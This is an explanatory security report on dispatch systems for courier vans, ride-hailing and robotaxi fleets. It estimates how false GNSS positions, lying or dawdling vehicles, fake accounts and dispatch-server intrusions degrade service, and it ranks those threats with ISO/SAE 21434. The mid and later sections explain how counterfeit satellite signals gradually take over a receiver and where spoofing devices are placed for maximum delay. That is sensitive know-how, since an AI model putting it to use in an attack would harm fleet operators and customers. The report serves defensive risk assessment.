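# Securing learned dispatch systems against false sensor data and unauthorised access

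## How sensor data becomes vehicle movements, and where it can be falsified

Dispatch means deciding which vehicle or robot does which job, when, and by what route. Software does much of this for ride-hailing companies, parcel fleets, robotaxi operators and automated warehouses. It continuously takes in positions, sensor readings and customer requests, and sends out orders that drivers and machines carry out. Anyone who can falsify those inputs or break into the software can therefore remotely delay, divert or strand vehicles, or steal what they carry.

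In this report, a dispatch rule is any rule, written or learned, that assigns vehicles to jobs. A learned dispatch policy is a dispatch rule produced by training on data or in simulation. The dispatcher is the central software that receives reports and requests and issues assignments; a person in that role is a human dispatcher. Learned policies have dispatched vehicles in commercial services for some years. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes one that the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi made its primary mode of dispatch in a major international market. In live comparisons with the existing system, the policy raised total driver income by a little over 1.3%.

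The running example is an invented fleet of 30 courier vans in one city. The fleet receives 2 requests a minute, or 120 an hour. That is four per van each hour, so the fleet keeps up only if each van finishes a job every 15 minutes on average. Suppose the average job takes 13 minutes, including the drive to the pickup. Then about 26 vans are busy at any moment and 4 are spare.

### One assignment from end to end

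As Van 21 drives through the centre, its satellite receiver works out its position from the timing of signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo. Sensors at the wheels measure speed, and a self-driving van would also have cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Each of these supplies a sensor stream, a continuing series of measurements. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (Yu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) describes the chain that nearly all sensors share. A physical quantity acts on the sensor, which puts out a voltage. Ideally the voltage is proportional to the quantity: v(t) = α·s(t), where s(t) is the physical signal and α is the sensor's sensitivity. A converter turns the voltage into numbers, a controller computes a command from those numbers alone, even if they are wrong, and a motor or brake carries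 out the command.

The van's computer next combines the streams into a single estimate of position, a step called sensor fusion. Satellite fixes tend to jump about when the van is among tall buildings, while wheel measurements are smooth but drift further from the true position with every kilometre, so each can correct the other.

The vehicle then sends the estimate to the dispatcher in a short message. *A Location Validation Technique to Mitigate GPS Spoofing Attacks in IEEE 802.11p* (Samaddar and Easwaran, 2024) models a rental fleet in which each report holds the vehicle's identity, latitude, longitude, bearing and time of sending. The server keeps a table of the latest report from each vehicle. It repeatedly forecasts demand at each station, forecasts how many vehicles will be there (partly from the position reports), and draws vehicles from neighbouring stations wherever demand exceeds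 supply.

*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DiDi's live service matches orders to drivers. At fixed intervals, the system collects open orders and available drivers and discards pairs that break its rules on pickup distance or service area. For each remaining pair, prediction models estimate whether the driver will answer the offer and whether either side will cancel afterwards. A hand-written formula combines these estimates with business values into one score per pair, and a matching algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. The GenMatch model replaces the prediction, scoring and matching stages with one neural network, which selects pairs one at a time and removes every other pair that shares the chosen order or driver. In 14-day live tests in three cities, it raised the completion rate by 3.86% and cut average pickup time by 1.84% compared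 with the older pipeline.

After the order goes out, the system records whether van 21 collected the parcel, and that record becomes training data. Liu and colleagues train their network to reproduce the pairs that ended in completed trips, and pairs the system never offered to a driver have no service outcome to learn from. A false position can therefore do harm on the road and again when the next version of the policy learns from the resulting cancellations.

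### What the software learns

A courier dispatcher of this kind would learn to predict how many requests each district will produce in the next half-hour and how long each drive takes at that time of day. Newer systems also learn the assignment policy, often by reinforcement learning. In the standard terms, given in *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Li, 2019), the learning program receives a state at each step, selects an action according to its policy, and obtains a numerical reward. Without being given labels for the right action, it learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward over the long run.

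*Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (Dai, Wu and Zhang, 2025) simulates a fleet of 300 electric robotaxis in Manhattan, divided into 10 regions. Request rates, trip times and fares come from New York trip records of July 2022. The state includes the number of vehicles by region, time left on the current task and battery level, as well as the waiting requests and the chargers. Every five minutes, the policy directs each vehicle to take a trip, move empty to another region, charge, or carry on as before. The reward is the fare minus the cost of empty driving and charging.

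Training alternates between running the current policy through simulated days and adjusting it. The adjustment rests on a quantity called the advantage, which for a single instruction to a single vehicle comes to

A = r − g/(TN) + h(next state) − h(current state).

Here r is the immediate reward, g is the average reward per day, and TN is the number of instructions in a day (288 time steps times 300 vehicles, or 86,400). The function h estimates how much better than average the fleet's situation is. At the trained policy's $390,000 a day, g/(TN) is about $4.50, so an instruction has a positive advantage only if its immediate reward plus the change in the fleet's situation exceeds that amount. A good fare into a district with no onward demand can fall short. Training makes instructions with a positive advantage more likely and limits how far the policy can shift in one round.

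The policy reached 91% of a theoretical upper bound on reward. A fixed rule that gives each request to the best-charged of the nearest vehicles reached 81%, and a plan computed for an idealised, infinitely large fleet reached 69%. The policy still reached 89% without repositioning empty vehicles, so most of the gain came from choosing which requests to serve. This matters for security because that choice depends on where the rest of the fleet is and will soon be. The simulator always supplied true counts. Dai and colleagues tested the policy against shifts in demand, random trip durations and a finer map, but not against incorrect records of vehicle locations.

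### Five points of attack

An attacker can target the physical signal, the vehicle's estimate, the message, the identities behind reports and requests, or the dispatch software and its rules. *UN Regulation No. 155*, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union in January 2025, has entries for all five in its table of threats that vehicle manufacturers must consider. However, the duties fall on manufacturers, and the table has no entry for a learned dispatch policy. *UN R155* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) lists a British proposal from April 2026 to amend the table to take account of operator risks.

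The physical signal is the first place where data can be falsified, because a sensor responds to any signal of the right kind, whoever produced it. Yu and colleagues use the term signal injection for manipulating a system's surroundings so that it misperceives them. Spoofing means supplying a false signal, measurement or identity that the receiver takes for a true one, and counterfeit satellite signals are the best-known case. The UN table also includes a much cruder method, holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. A cargo thief gains if the tracking map shows a stolen van on its usual round. A state may interfere with satellite reception across a whole region for military reasons, and the courier fleet's thirty vans then lose their positions even though they were not the target.

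Fusion should make the vehicle's estimate harder to corrupt than any one stream, because an attacker has to defeat several sensors or the software that weighs them. But *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) describes the security of fusion-based positioning as a major concern, and argues that earlier studies overlooked how a vehicle's own motion affects the success of satellite spoofing. People with physical access to the vehicle can tamper with the data more easily. The UN table lists devices plugged into the diagnostic port and falsified records of mileage, speed and direction. Such records are as likely to come from a driver hiding a detour as from a saboteur. A corrupted estimate does immediate harm in a self-driving van, because the van steers by it.

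Position reports can be falsified on their way to the server even when everything aboard the van is working correctly. Samaddar and Easwaran consider a malicious device near the vehicle that alters the reports or resends old ones. The driver notices nothing, but the server counts the van towards the wrong station. In their worked example, a longitude is changed from 84.24 to 80.24 degrees. Even a simple plausibility check would catch that jump of more than 400 kilometres, so a saboteur who wanted to go unnoticed would have to make much smaller changes. A thief may only need to read the reports, because they show which van is standing still and where.

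False identities are a separate weakness, because a dispatch system assigns jobs to accounts, which may not have real vehicles or customers behind them. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many users. According to *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (2020), ordinary development tools can create hundreds or thousands of virtual smartphones that report false positions. An attacker could use fake van accounts to take jobs that are never done, or fake customer accounts to send real vans to addresses where no customer is waiting. The attacker could be a prankster, a rival firm, or a thief who wants a loaded van in a quiet street. False traffic in a navigation app could also harm a courier company that uses the app's travel times, even if the company isn't the target.

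Of the five points, only the dispatch software has a criminal case that shows an attack from start to finish. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a group repeatedly broke into the taxi dispatch system at New York's JFK airport between November 2019 and November 2020 and moved chosen taxis to the front of the queue for $10 each time. The Record's *Two Queens men sentenced for hacking into JFK airport taxi dispatch system* reports prison terms of four and two years and lists bribery among the ways the group tried to get in. The sensors were correct and no taxis were harmed, but drivers who did not pay waited longer. Insiders can attack the system without breaking in, and the UN table lists abuse of privileges by staff first. It also lists remotely unlocked cargo doors and deleted event logs. A learned policy adds further vulnerabilities. *A Survey of AI-Related Cyber Security Risks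 and Countermeasures in Mobility-as-a-Service* (Chu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) lists inputs crafted to produce wrong outputs, malicious training data, and the copying of a model through repeated queries.

### The vocabulary of protection

Security engineers sort harms by the property the attacker destroys. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, from the American standards institute NIST, defines three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and includes authenticity. Availability means timely and reliable access to and use of information. The standard grades the loss of each as low, moderate or high, depending on whether the expected effect is limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic.

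For the courier fleet, confidentiality covers customers' addresses and the whereabouts of valuable loads. Integrity covers positions, orders and the policy itself. Availability is the easiest to quantify. Requests arrive at 2 a minute, so if the dispatcher stops for 20 minutes, 40 pile up. At 13 minutes a job, 30 vans can handle about 2.3 requests a minute, so the fleet needs about two hours to clear the backlog.

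Four kinds of control protect these properties, and people often confuse them. Authentication, as NIST defines it, verifies the identity of a user, process or device. Authorisation determines what that party may do; NIST defines *authorization* as a right or permission to access a system resource. Van 21 may prove its identity and still have no right to read another van's route. Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. Logging produces an audit log, which records who or what did what, when, and on which data, for investigators to check later.

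None of the four shows that a position is true. If counterfeit satellite signals cause van 21's receiver to calculate a false position, the van will still report it in a properly authenticated, encrypted and logged message. Automatic safeguards against breakdown can miss the problem as well. DiDi's new engine has a fallback mode that, according to Liu and colleagues, sends work back to the older engine after malformed outputs, timeouts and serving failures. A false but plausible position need not cause any of these, so the engine can assign the wrong van in a well-formed output without triggering the fallback.

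### How one false report reaches vans that nobody attacked

A central dispatcher is efficient because it assigns all vehicles and jobs together, but this also means that an error about one vehicle or job can affect the assignments of others. Suppose three vans are free and two requests are open, one at a pharmacy and one at a print shop. The dispatcher minimises the total driving time to the pickups.

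| Van | To the pharmacy | To the print shop |
|---|---|---|
| Van 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Van 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Van 21, true position | 15 | 16 |
| Van 21, false position | 1 | 5 |

With true positions, the system sends van 7 to the pharmacy and van 12 to the print shop, for a total of 9 minutes. If only van 21's position is falsified, the system sends van 21 to the pharmacy and van 7 to the print shop, and gives van 12 no job, because this pairing appears to take only 5 minutes in total. It actually takes 19. The instructions for vans 7 and 12 both change even though all the data about them is correct. The pharmacy waits 15 minutes instead of 3, while the print shop gets its van 2 minutes sooner, so customer complaints would not point clearly to van 21.

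With a learned policy, an error in one vehicle's location also affects decisions about other vehicles. In the robotaxi system of Dai and colleagues, the network handles vehicles one after another and updates the state after each instruction, so a vehicle recorded in the wrong region changes the counts used to decide where the next one goes. Forecasts carry the error further, since a van wrongly counted towards a district can leave that district with too few vans.

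The false report added 10 minutes of driving across two jobs, or 5 minutes each. If two in every five jobs were delayed this much, the fleet's average would rise from 13 minutes to 15, and all four spare vans would be in use. If the average rose further, the queue would grow for as long as the attack lasted, delaying even customers who had never been near van 21.

*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) formalises the cause. The server plans from a perceived state, made up of reports, while the true state determines what happens on the road. In the paper's simulations with San Francisco taxi demand, a single hostile vehicle destabilised a fleet with 35 honest ones, so that the combined number of waiting and cancelled requests kept rising over two simulated days. The dispatcher in those runs had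 no defence, and the hostile vehicle both reported false positions and ignored every job it received, whereas van 21's honest driver would eventually have reached the pharmacy despite its receiver's false position.

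## Estimating what false positions and uncooperative vehicles would cost a fleet

An operator deciding what to spend on defences needs to know how much service the fleet would lose to each kind of attack, and how many bad vehicles it could have before it fell behind. For the courier fleet, a convenient unit of service is the van-minute. The vans supply 30 van-minutes every minute and normal work uses 26, so an attack can waste 4 per minute before the queue starts to grow.

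### Counterfeit satellite signals on a Manhattan street map

In *Location Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Fleets* (2023), Yang, Estornell and Vorobeychik tried to estimate how counterfeit satellite signals would affect a whole fleet. Most earlier research had dealt with one vehicle at a time. They simulated 1 to 20 self-driving taxis on the streets within 500 or 1,000 metres of 350 Fifth Avenue in Manhattan. Travel times came from Uber's records for Fridays at 5 pm in March 2020, when the pandemic was reducing traffic.

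The attacker has 1, 5 or 10 spoofing devices. Each device stands at an intersection and makes every arriving fleet vehicle locate itself at a different one. The vehicle then takes the turn that would be correct at that other intersection. To keep the attack physically plausible, the false position must lie within a set distance of the true one, and the real intersection must allow that turn.

The paper measures damage by the delay ratio:

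delay ratio = (travel time under attack − normal travel time) / normal travel time.

A ratio of 0 means no effect, and a ratio of 1 means trips take twice as long. The table gives results for the larger map when both the devices and the false positions they produce stay fixed. The "optimised" column shows the best attack an exact optimisation program could find. In the "one at a time" column, the attacker places each device where it adds the most harm, without reconsidering the earlier ones.

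| Devices | Vehicles | Optimised | One at a time | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Ten well-placed devices raised the average trip time of 20 vehicles from 253 seconds to about 435. Ten randomly placed devices added about 5 seconds, so nearly all the damage depended on knowing where to put them. A single device barely affected a fleet of five. When the devices could move around the city, such as on cars or drones, ten of them doubled the travel time of 20 vehicles.

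These figures are rough because the paper is inconsistent. Two of its tables are labelled as covering fixed devices, changeable false positions, the larger map and the shorter spoofing distance, but for ten devices against 20 vehicles, one gives a delay ratio of 0.16 and the other 0.85. The 0.16 is hard to believe, since an attacker who can change the false positions can also leave them alone and get 0.72. The 0.72 is uncertain too, because another table with the same label as its source gives 0.52. The text also reports delays of 100% to 180% when new requests keep arriving, but the table it cites shows 11% to 52%.

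The contradictions matter less than they might for the courier fleet, because all the published figures for ten optimally placed devices against 20 vehicles are above the delay it can absorb, though one is only just above. The fleet's jobs can stretch from 13 minutes to 15, a delay ratio of about 0.15, before the queue starts to grow. At a ratio of 0.72, a job would take 22.4 minutes and 30 vans could serve 1.34 requests a minute, so the queue would grow by about 40 requests an hour. At the same proportion of devices to vehicles, the attacker would need 15 devices.

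Whether anyone could achieve this depends on the model's assumptions, two of which heavily favour the attacker. The first is that the vehicles rely only on satellite positions, whereas a self-driving van that compared them with its wheel speeds and lidar might detect a false one. The second is that the attacker knows the street network, the travel times, how vehicles choose their routes, and the current state of every vehicle in the fleet. Yang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could learn the vehicles' current state through a separate break-in at the fleet management service, but that break-in might well let the attacker change the assignments directly, without needing devices on street corners.

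Other simplifications make the damage look smaller. In most of the experiments, each vehicle has one fixed destination, so a late vehicle does not keep the next customer waiting. Detours also don't add to congestion. The delay ratio measures driving time, but a fleet with little spare capacity can lose far more in waiting time.

### Why the worst attack is hard to compute, and why that protects nobody

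The attacker in this model may try to delay the fleet as much as possible while every passenger still reaches the right place, which makes the attack harder to notice. Alternatively, the attacker may try to cause as many wrong drop-offs as possible by making vehicles register that they have arrived when they have not.

Yang and colleagues prove that finding the worst delay is NP-hard. This means that a fast method guaranteed to solve every case would also solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems, for which nobody has found a fast method. Their argument goes as follows. If a vehicle returns to an intersection where the false position has not changed, it makes the same turn as before and circles forever. A delay attack that still gets the passenger there must therefore lead the vehicle along a route that never repeats an intersection, and the worst attack uses the longest such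 route. The proof constructs a map on which the attacker controls every turn and every street takes one unit of time. Apart from the start and the destination, the map has n intersections. The trip can last n + 1 units only if some route passes through all n exactly once, and deciding whether such a route exists is a classic NP-hard problem. (The paper names the closed-loop version, the Hamiltonian cycle, while its construction tests for an open path. Both are NP-hard, so the conclusion stands.)

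The NP-hardness result gives fleet managers little reassurance, although the paper presents it as positive for them. NP-hardness means that no known fast method works on every possible map. An attacker has only one map to solve, and the optimisation program handled a real part of Manhattan with 20 vehicles. The attacker also does not need to find the worst attack. Adding devices one at a time requires no sophisticated mathematics and still produced a delay ratio of 0.37, more than twice what the courier fleet can absorb.

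The hardness result also doesn't extend to wrong drop-offs. For fixed devices, Yang and colleagues prove that a simple, fast procedure finds the best possible attack. Their tables don't include counts of wrong drop-offs, so an operator has to estimate that harm separately. For a courier, wrong drop-offs could cost more than delays, because a parcel left at the wrong address may never reach the customer.

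### How many slow vehicles a fleet can carry

A vehicle can waste the fleet's time just by being slow, without any false signal. *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop* (Francos, Garces and Gil, 2025) studies vehicles that accept jobs and then delay them, such as drivers who stop for a break after accepting a request or take a longer route because they earn by the mile. Each bad vehicle adds up to Δ minutes on the way to the pickup and up to Δ more on the way to the drop-off. The operator would remove a vehicle that delayed longer than that, so each job loses at most 2Δ minutes.

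The paper asks when such a fleet is stable, meaning that the number of open requests does not grow without limit. The answer needs five more quantities:

- N is the number of vehicles, and F is the fraction of them that are bad.
- E[η] is the average number of new requests per minute.
- D_min is a lower limit on the average time per job: the trip itself, plus the least empty driving that could bring vehicles from where drop-offs happen to where pickups happen.
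- D_max is an upper limit on the average time per job when the dispatcher picks an available vehicle at random.

The first bound concerns random assignment. In one minute the fleet supplies N vehicle-minutes. If a fraction F of the new jobs goes to bad vehicles, and each of those jobs wastes 2Δ minutes, the waste comes to 2ΔF·E[η]. The jobs themselves need at least E[η]·D_min. The fleet therefore falls behind if

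N − 2ΔF·E[η] < E[η]·D_min,

and solving for F gives

F > (N − E[η]·D_min) / (2Δ·E[η]).

The top of the fraction is the fleet's spare time. The bottom is the time it would waste if every vehicle were bad.

If the couriers' present dispatcher already matches vans to jobs about as well as possible, D_min is 13 minutes. With D_max at 15 minutes and Δ at 5 minutes, the threshold is (30 − 26) / 20 = 0.2, so by this formula the fleet fails once more than six of its 30 vans dawdle.

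The second bound gives a fleet size that is large enough. Under random assignment an honest vehicle needs at most D_max minutes per job on average, and a bad one at most D_max + 2Δ. If the bad fraction never exceeds F_max, the work arriving each minute is at most E[η]·D_max + 2Δ·E[η]·F_max. A fleet keeps up if it has at least that many vehicles:

N ≥ E[η]·D_max + 2Δ·E[η]·F_max.

To tolerate F = 0.3, the courier company would need 30 + 6 = 36 vans. The bound compares averages, so 36 vans may not be enough in an hour when requests bunch together.

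This second result also holds for nearest-vehicle matching, in which the dispatcher pairs available vehicles with new requests to minimise total travel time. The pairing with the least travel time should never take longer on average than a random one, so a fleet large enough for random assignment is also large enough for matching. The argument is optimistic in assuming that the dispatcher can minimise travel times that already include the bad vehicles' delays, which a real dispatcher cannot know in advance.

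A more serious weakness of the first bound is that it assumes bad vehicles receive jobs in proportion to their numbers. Slow vehicles are free less often and so receive fewer, a point made in the paper's appendix. This makes the second bound safer but undermines the first. In the courier fleet, an honest van finishes 4.6 jobs an hour at 13 minutes each, and a dawdling one finishes 2.6 at 23 minutes. With nine bad vans, the fleet can still do just over the 120 jobs an hour it needs. A tenth, at F = 0.33, makes it fall short. So 0.2 works as an early warning, but exceeding it does not prove that the fleet will fail.

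For 30 vans, the second bound guarantees stability only when F is zero. When F is above zero but below the point of certain failure, stability depends on how well the dispatcher keeps empty drives short. A company that wants a guarantee can get one by adding vans, and six more would make this fleet a fifth larger. The advantage of adding vans is that nobody has to identify the slow drivers.

### What the bounds predicted for San Francisco taxis

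Francos, Garces and Gil tested both bounds in simulation, with ride requests drawn from real San Francisco taxi records. The map covers a radius of 1,500 metres around the financial district and has 1,026 intersections. About 1.02 requests arrive per minute. Bad taxis always waste the full 15 minutes at each end. The results are averages over 100 simulated runs of 12 hours each.

The trip takes 16.27 minutes on average, and a randomly chosen taxi needs up to 17.62 minutes to reach the pickup. These drives are long for such a small area because the simulation allows a full minute for each street segment. The two times add up to a D_max of 33.89 minutes, so an honest fleet needs 1.02 × 33.89 = 34.6 taxis, rounded up to 35.

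The paper puts the failure threshold for 35 taxis at one half, although its stated inputs give about 0.57. Above the threshold, at F = 3/5 and 4/5, open requests kept piling up under both random assignment and matching. They also piled up under random assignment at F = 2/5, well below the threshold. The paper attributes this to D_min, which assumes much shorter empty drives than random assignment produces. The formula can therefore err in either direction, because it overstates how many jobs slow vehicles take and understates how much driving all vehicles do.

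The second bound worked better. It requires 47 taxis at F = 2/5, 53 at F = 3/5 and 59 at F = 4/5. With fleets of those sizes, the number of open requests levelled off under both assignment methods. The paper stresses that enlarging the fleet this way takes fewer additional honest taxis than there were bad ones in the original fleet. At F = 2/5, 14 of the original 35 taxis are bad, and the enlarged fleet has only seven more honest taxis. But the bad fraction stays the same as the fleet grows, so the operator has to add 12 taxis to gain those seven.

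### When uncooperative vehicles also lie

A dawdling van spends 23 minutes on each job it spoils, which limits the damage it can do. A van that reports false positions and never collects anything isn't limited in this way, because it can appear to be beside every new pickup. Its share of the jobs may therefore far exceed its share of the fleet, and formulas based on F no longer apply.

The number of requests lost depends on whether the dispatcher reconsiders its assignments. Suppose that courier customers cancel after 20 minutes and the dispatcher never reassigns a job. A van that reports false positions then blocks one request every 20 minutes, or three an hour. Six such vans would lose 18 of the 120 requests that arrive each hour, and the other 24 vans could still serve the rest. If the dispatcher recalculates its assignments every minute, it can give a blocked request to another van. But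 a van can then also report a new false position every minute, and so send vans that report accurately back and forth between jobs.

In *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs on the same San Francisco map over four simulated days. They varied the share of lying vehicles and how much those vehicles knew. The dispatcher that recalculated was especially vulnerable to well-informed attackers, who could predict which requests the honest taxis were about to receive and claim those requests first. Attackers who saw only the open requests and did not coordinate often targeted the same request and generally did less harm.

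The study also shows that queue length, which many control rooms watch, can be a misleading measure of service. When requests expire, the queue cannot grow without limit, however bad the service. In the courier example, it would never hold many more than 40 requests (2 a minute for 20 minutes), even if no van collected a single parcel and 120 customers an hour gave up. In the simulations, the queue stayed level while cancellations continued to mount. The total of cancelled requests is the figure to watch, but the company needs to know its normal level beforehand, because even fully honest fleets went on losing requests when the researchers halved the time that customers would wait.

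This helps in interpreting the 2026 simulations by Francos and colleagues, in which a single hostile taxi destabilised a fleet of 35 honest ones. The calculated minimum was 34.6 taxis, rounded up to 35, so the fleet had almost no spare time. The definition of stability is also strict, because the expected total of cancellations must stop growing at some point. A courier company that lost one parcel a month to a hostile driver indefinitely would count as unstable. The result shows that one hostile taxi can cause lasting losses in a tightly sized fleet, but it doesn't mean that every such fleet would collapse.

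The same simulations show that spare vehicles are still useful after hostile taxis have been removed. Here a monitor removed hostile taxis once it had enough evidence, and a planner chose assignments by simulating future demand. With 35 honest taxis and a 10-minute planning horizon, cancellations could keep accumulating after the removal because the fleet never cleared its backlog. With 49 honest taxis, one hostile taxi and a 30-minute horizon, the planner had fewer open requests and cancellations than a simpler dispatcher with the same monitor.

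### Ranking the threats

An estimate of damage does not measure how likely an attack is. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, contains a procedure for combining the two. ISO (2021) lists the first edition, from August 2021, as the published version. In *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on a replacement to start in 2026 and take at least three years. According to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021), the standard applies to the electrical and electronic systems in vehicles, including their components and interfaces. A courier company that applied the procedure to a dispatch server in a data centre would be using it outside that scope.

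*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises the steps of the standard's risk assessment. The analyst lists what needs protecting and how an attacker might compromise it, rates the impact, works out the possible routes of attack, and rates the feasibility of each on four levels from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but it gives three examples. One adds up scores for the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment an attack requires, and for how limited the opportunity is. The analyst considers the impact on safety, money, operations and privacy separately, as *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes.

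*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) shows part of the standard's example table for turning impact and feasibility ratings into a risk value. As feasibility rises from very low to high, a threat with major impact scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one with moderate impact scores 1, 2, 2 and 3. A threat with severe impact scores 5 at high feasibility and 4 at the next level down.

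To apply this, the courier company must define its severity levels. Suppose it rates delays, or the loss of up to a tenth of hourly requests, as moderate, the loss of up to half as major, and the loss of more than half as severe. The feasibility ratings below are illustrative judgements.

| Threat | Requests lost or left waiting per hour | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder stops or rewrites the dispatch rule | up to 120 | severe | medium | 4 |
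| Six drivers report false positions and collect nothing | 18 | major | medium | 3 |
| Six drivers dawdle for 5 minutes at each end | 0, but jobs take longer | moderate | high | 3 |
| An attacker places 15 spoofing devices at intersections | about 40 | major | low | 2 |

Dawdling takes no skill, but six lying drivers would have to collude and falsify their phones' positions. The intruder gets a medium rating because the group at JFK airport repeatedly broke into the taxi dispatch system over a year. The spoofing devices could cause a large delay, but they come last because the attacker needs a lot of equipment and up-to-date knowledge of the whole fleet. A full list would also include fake bookings, because they use up the same spare van-minutes.

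A one-point difference in risk score should not decide a budget, because two methods can score the same attack differently. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* rescored a Bluetooth spoofing attack that the standard uses as an example, and got a risk of 3 where the standard's own assessment gave 4.

Feasibility can also change abruptly. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) examines an attack on a single vehicle's lane keeping that works without inside knowledge of the target. Removing the need for that knowledge raised the feasibility rating by two levels. If the courier company's live van positions leaked, the rating for the spoofing devices might rise similarly, from low to high. Their risk value would then go from 2 to 4, the same as the intruder's. Keeping positions confidential therefore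 helps protect the fleet against spoofing as well as theft.

The same paper points out that the risk value takes no account of how hard an attack is to notice. A stealthy manipulation and a crude denial of service, which blocks a system outright, both score 5 if their impact is severe and their feasibility high. It adds a factor for evading detection to one of the standard's formulas. A simpler method for a dispatcher's analyst is to multiply the hourly loss by the number of hours before anyone is likely to react. If an intruder stops the courier dispatcher completely, customers complain at once, and a two-hour outage affects 240 requests. Six lying drivers who go unnoticed for a week of ten-hour days affect 1,260 requests, although their risk value is lower.

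After ranking the risks, the company can avoid, reduce, share (through insurance, for example) or retain each one. It might reasonably retain the risk of dawdling drivers, since the fleet can tolerate nine of them. When a company retains a risk based on an assumption like this, the standard requires it to record the reason, which it can then monitor. In this case, the company would monitor the average job time, because the assumption fails when that exceeds 15 minutes.

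## Checking satellite positions before using them

The attack with 15 spoofing devices ranked last among the courier company's threats. Interference that covers a whole region is far more common, and the company cannot stop it. But each van's receiver and the dispatcher that receives its reports can check a position before using it.

### How a receiver works out where it is

A navigation satellite transmits a repeating pattern of bits, called the ranging code, combined with a much slower message that gives the satellite's orbit and clock time. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it until it matches the incoming one. It uses the shift and the message to work out how long the signal took to arrive, then multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance. A signal from 20,000 kilometres up takes about 0.067 seconds to arrive, and a timing error of a millionth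 of a second changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

The receiver's own clock is never accurate enough for this, and its error enters every measurement equally. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b,

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the amount by which the receiver's clock runs ahead. Since x has three coordinates, there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for them.

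The calculation assumes that the signals came from the satellites. The codes and message format of ordinary civil signals are public, so anyone with suitable equipment can imitate them. The genuine signals are also so weak when they reach the ground that a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. Newer civil signals exist, but many ships receive only the original GPS one, according to Todd Humphreys, quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026).

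Jamming is the simplest interference. A transmitter fills the frequency with noise, the receiver loses the satellites, and it stops producing positions.

Rebroadcasting uses genuine signals. Someone receives them at a location A and retransmits them, which adds a delay d. Each measurement then becomes |A − sᵢ| + c·(b + d). Because the delay is the same for every satellite, the receiver attributes it to an error in its own clock and sets its clock behind by d. It also calculates its position as A, wherever it really is, so every van within range appears to be at A.

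Counterfeit satellite signals can make a receiver report any position. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, describes what usually happens in the worst-affected regions. Strong noise first blocks the genuine signals, so the receiver has to start its search again from scratch. It then finds the counterfeit signals, which are stronger than the noise. Most current receivers accept whatever place and time those signals give, so the reported position jumps.

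A gradual takeover causes no jump in the reported position. The attacker aligns the counterfeit signals with the genuine ones at the victim's antenna, raises their power until the receiver follows them, and only then begins to shift the position. In a field trial in June 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin used this method to turn a yacht off course, with the team's transmitter on board. The attacker has to know where the victim is throughout, which is much harder with 30 moving vans than with one yacht.

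### Ships that reported false positions

Most of the public evidence comes from ships, because they broadcast their positions openly, so satellite receiver errors appear in public data. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmits the position from the ship's receiver along with the ship's identity, speed and course, much as a van reports to its dispatcher.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, interference affected more than 1,100 ships in Gulf waters, according to *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* by the ship-tracking company Windward. Windward found 21 new clusters of ships with disrupted signals, some of them shown at airports, a nuclear power plant and other places on land. Lloyd's List, which reported on cargo ships off three Emirati ports, counted 276 that day. Its total reached 655 ships and 1,735 events by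 3 March, with most events lasting three to four hours. Windward counted more than 1,650 ships on 7 March. By 4 April, the naval information centre JMIC described the interference as sporadic and localised. The problem extended beyond the war, and PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* gives Windward's worldwide average for the third quarter of 2026 as 5,131 incidents a day.

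The broadest study, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), covers an earlier period. The Georgia Tech team analysed AIS reports from more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged a report if it put the ship on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 kilometres from the position predicted by the ship's previous motion. An episode began only when at least 70% of the reports in half an hour were flagged. The team found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes. Episodes on independent ships coincided in 31 places. The evidence of spoofing was strong in 22 of these, of which 13 matched outside reports or known conflicts and nine were new.

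The number of ships affected depends on the counting rule. For a one-day disturbance in the Gulf of Mexico on 31 December 2024, the half-hour rule gave 13 ships, while counting every ship with at least one failed report gave 1,196. Windward's figure and the one in Lloyd's List may therefore both be right.

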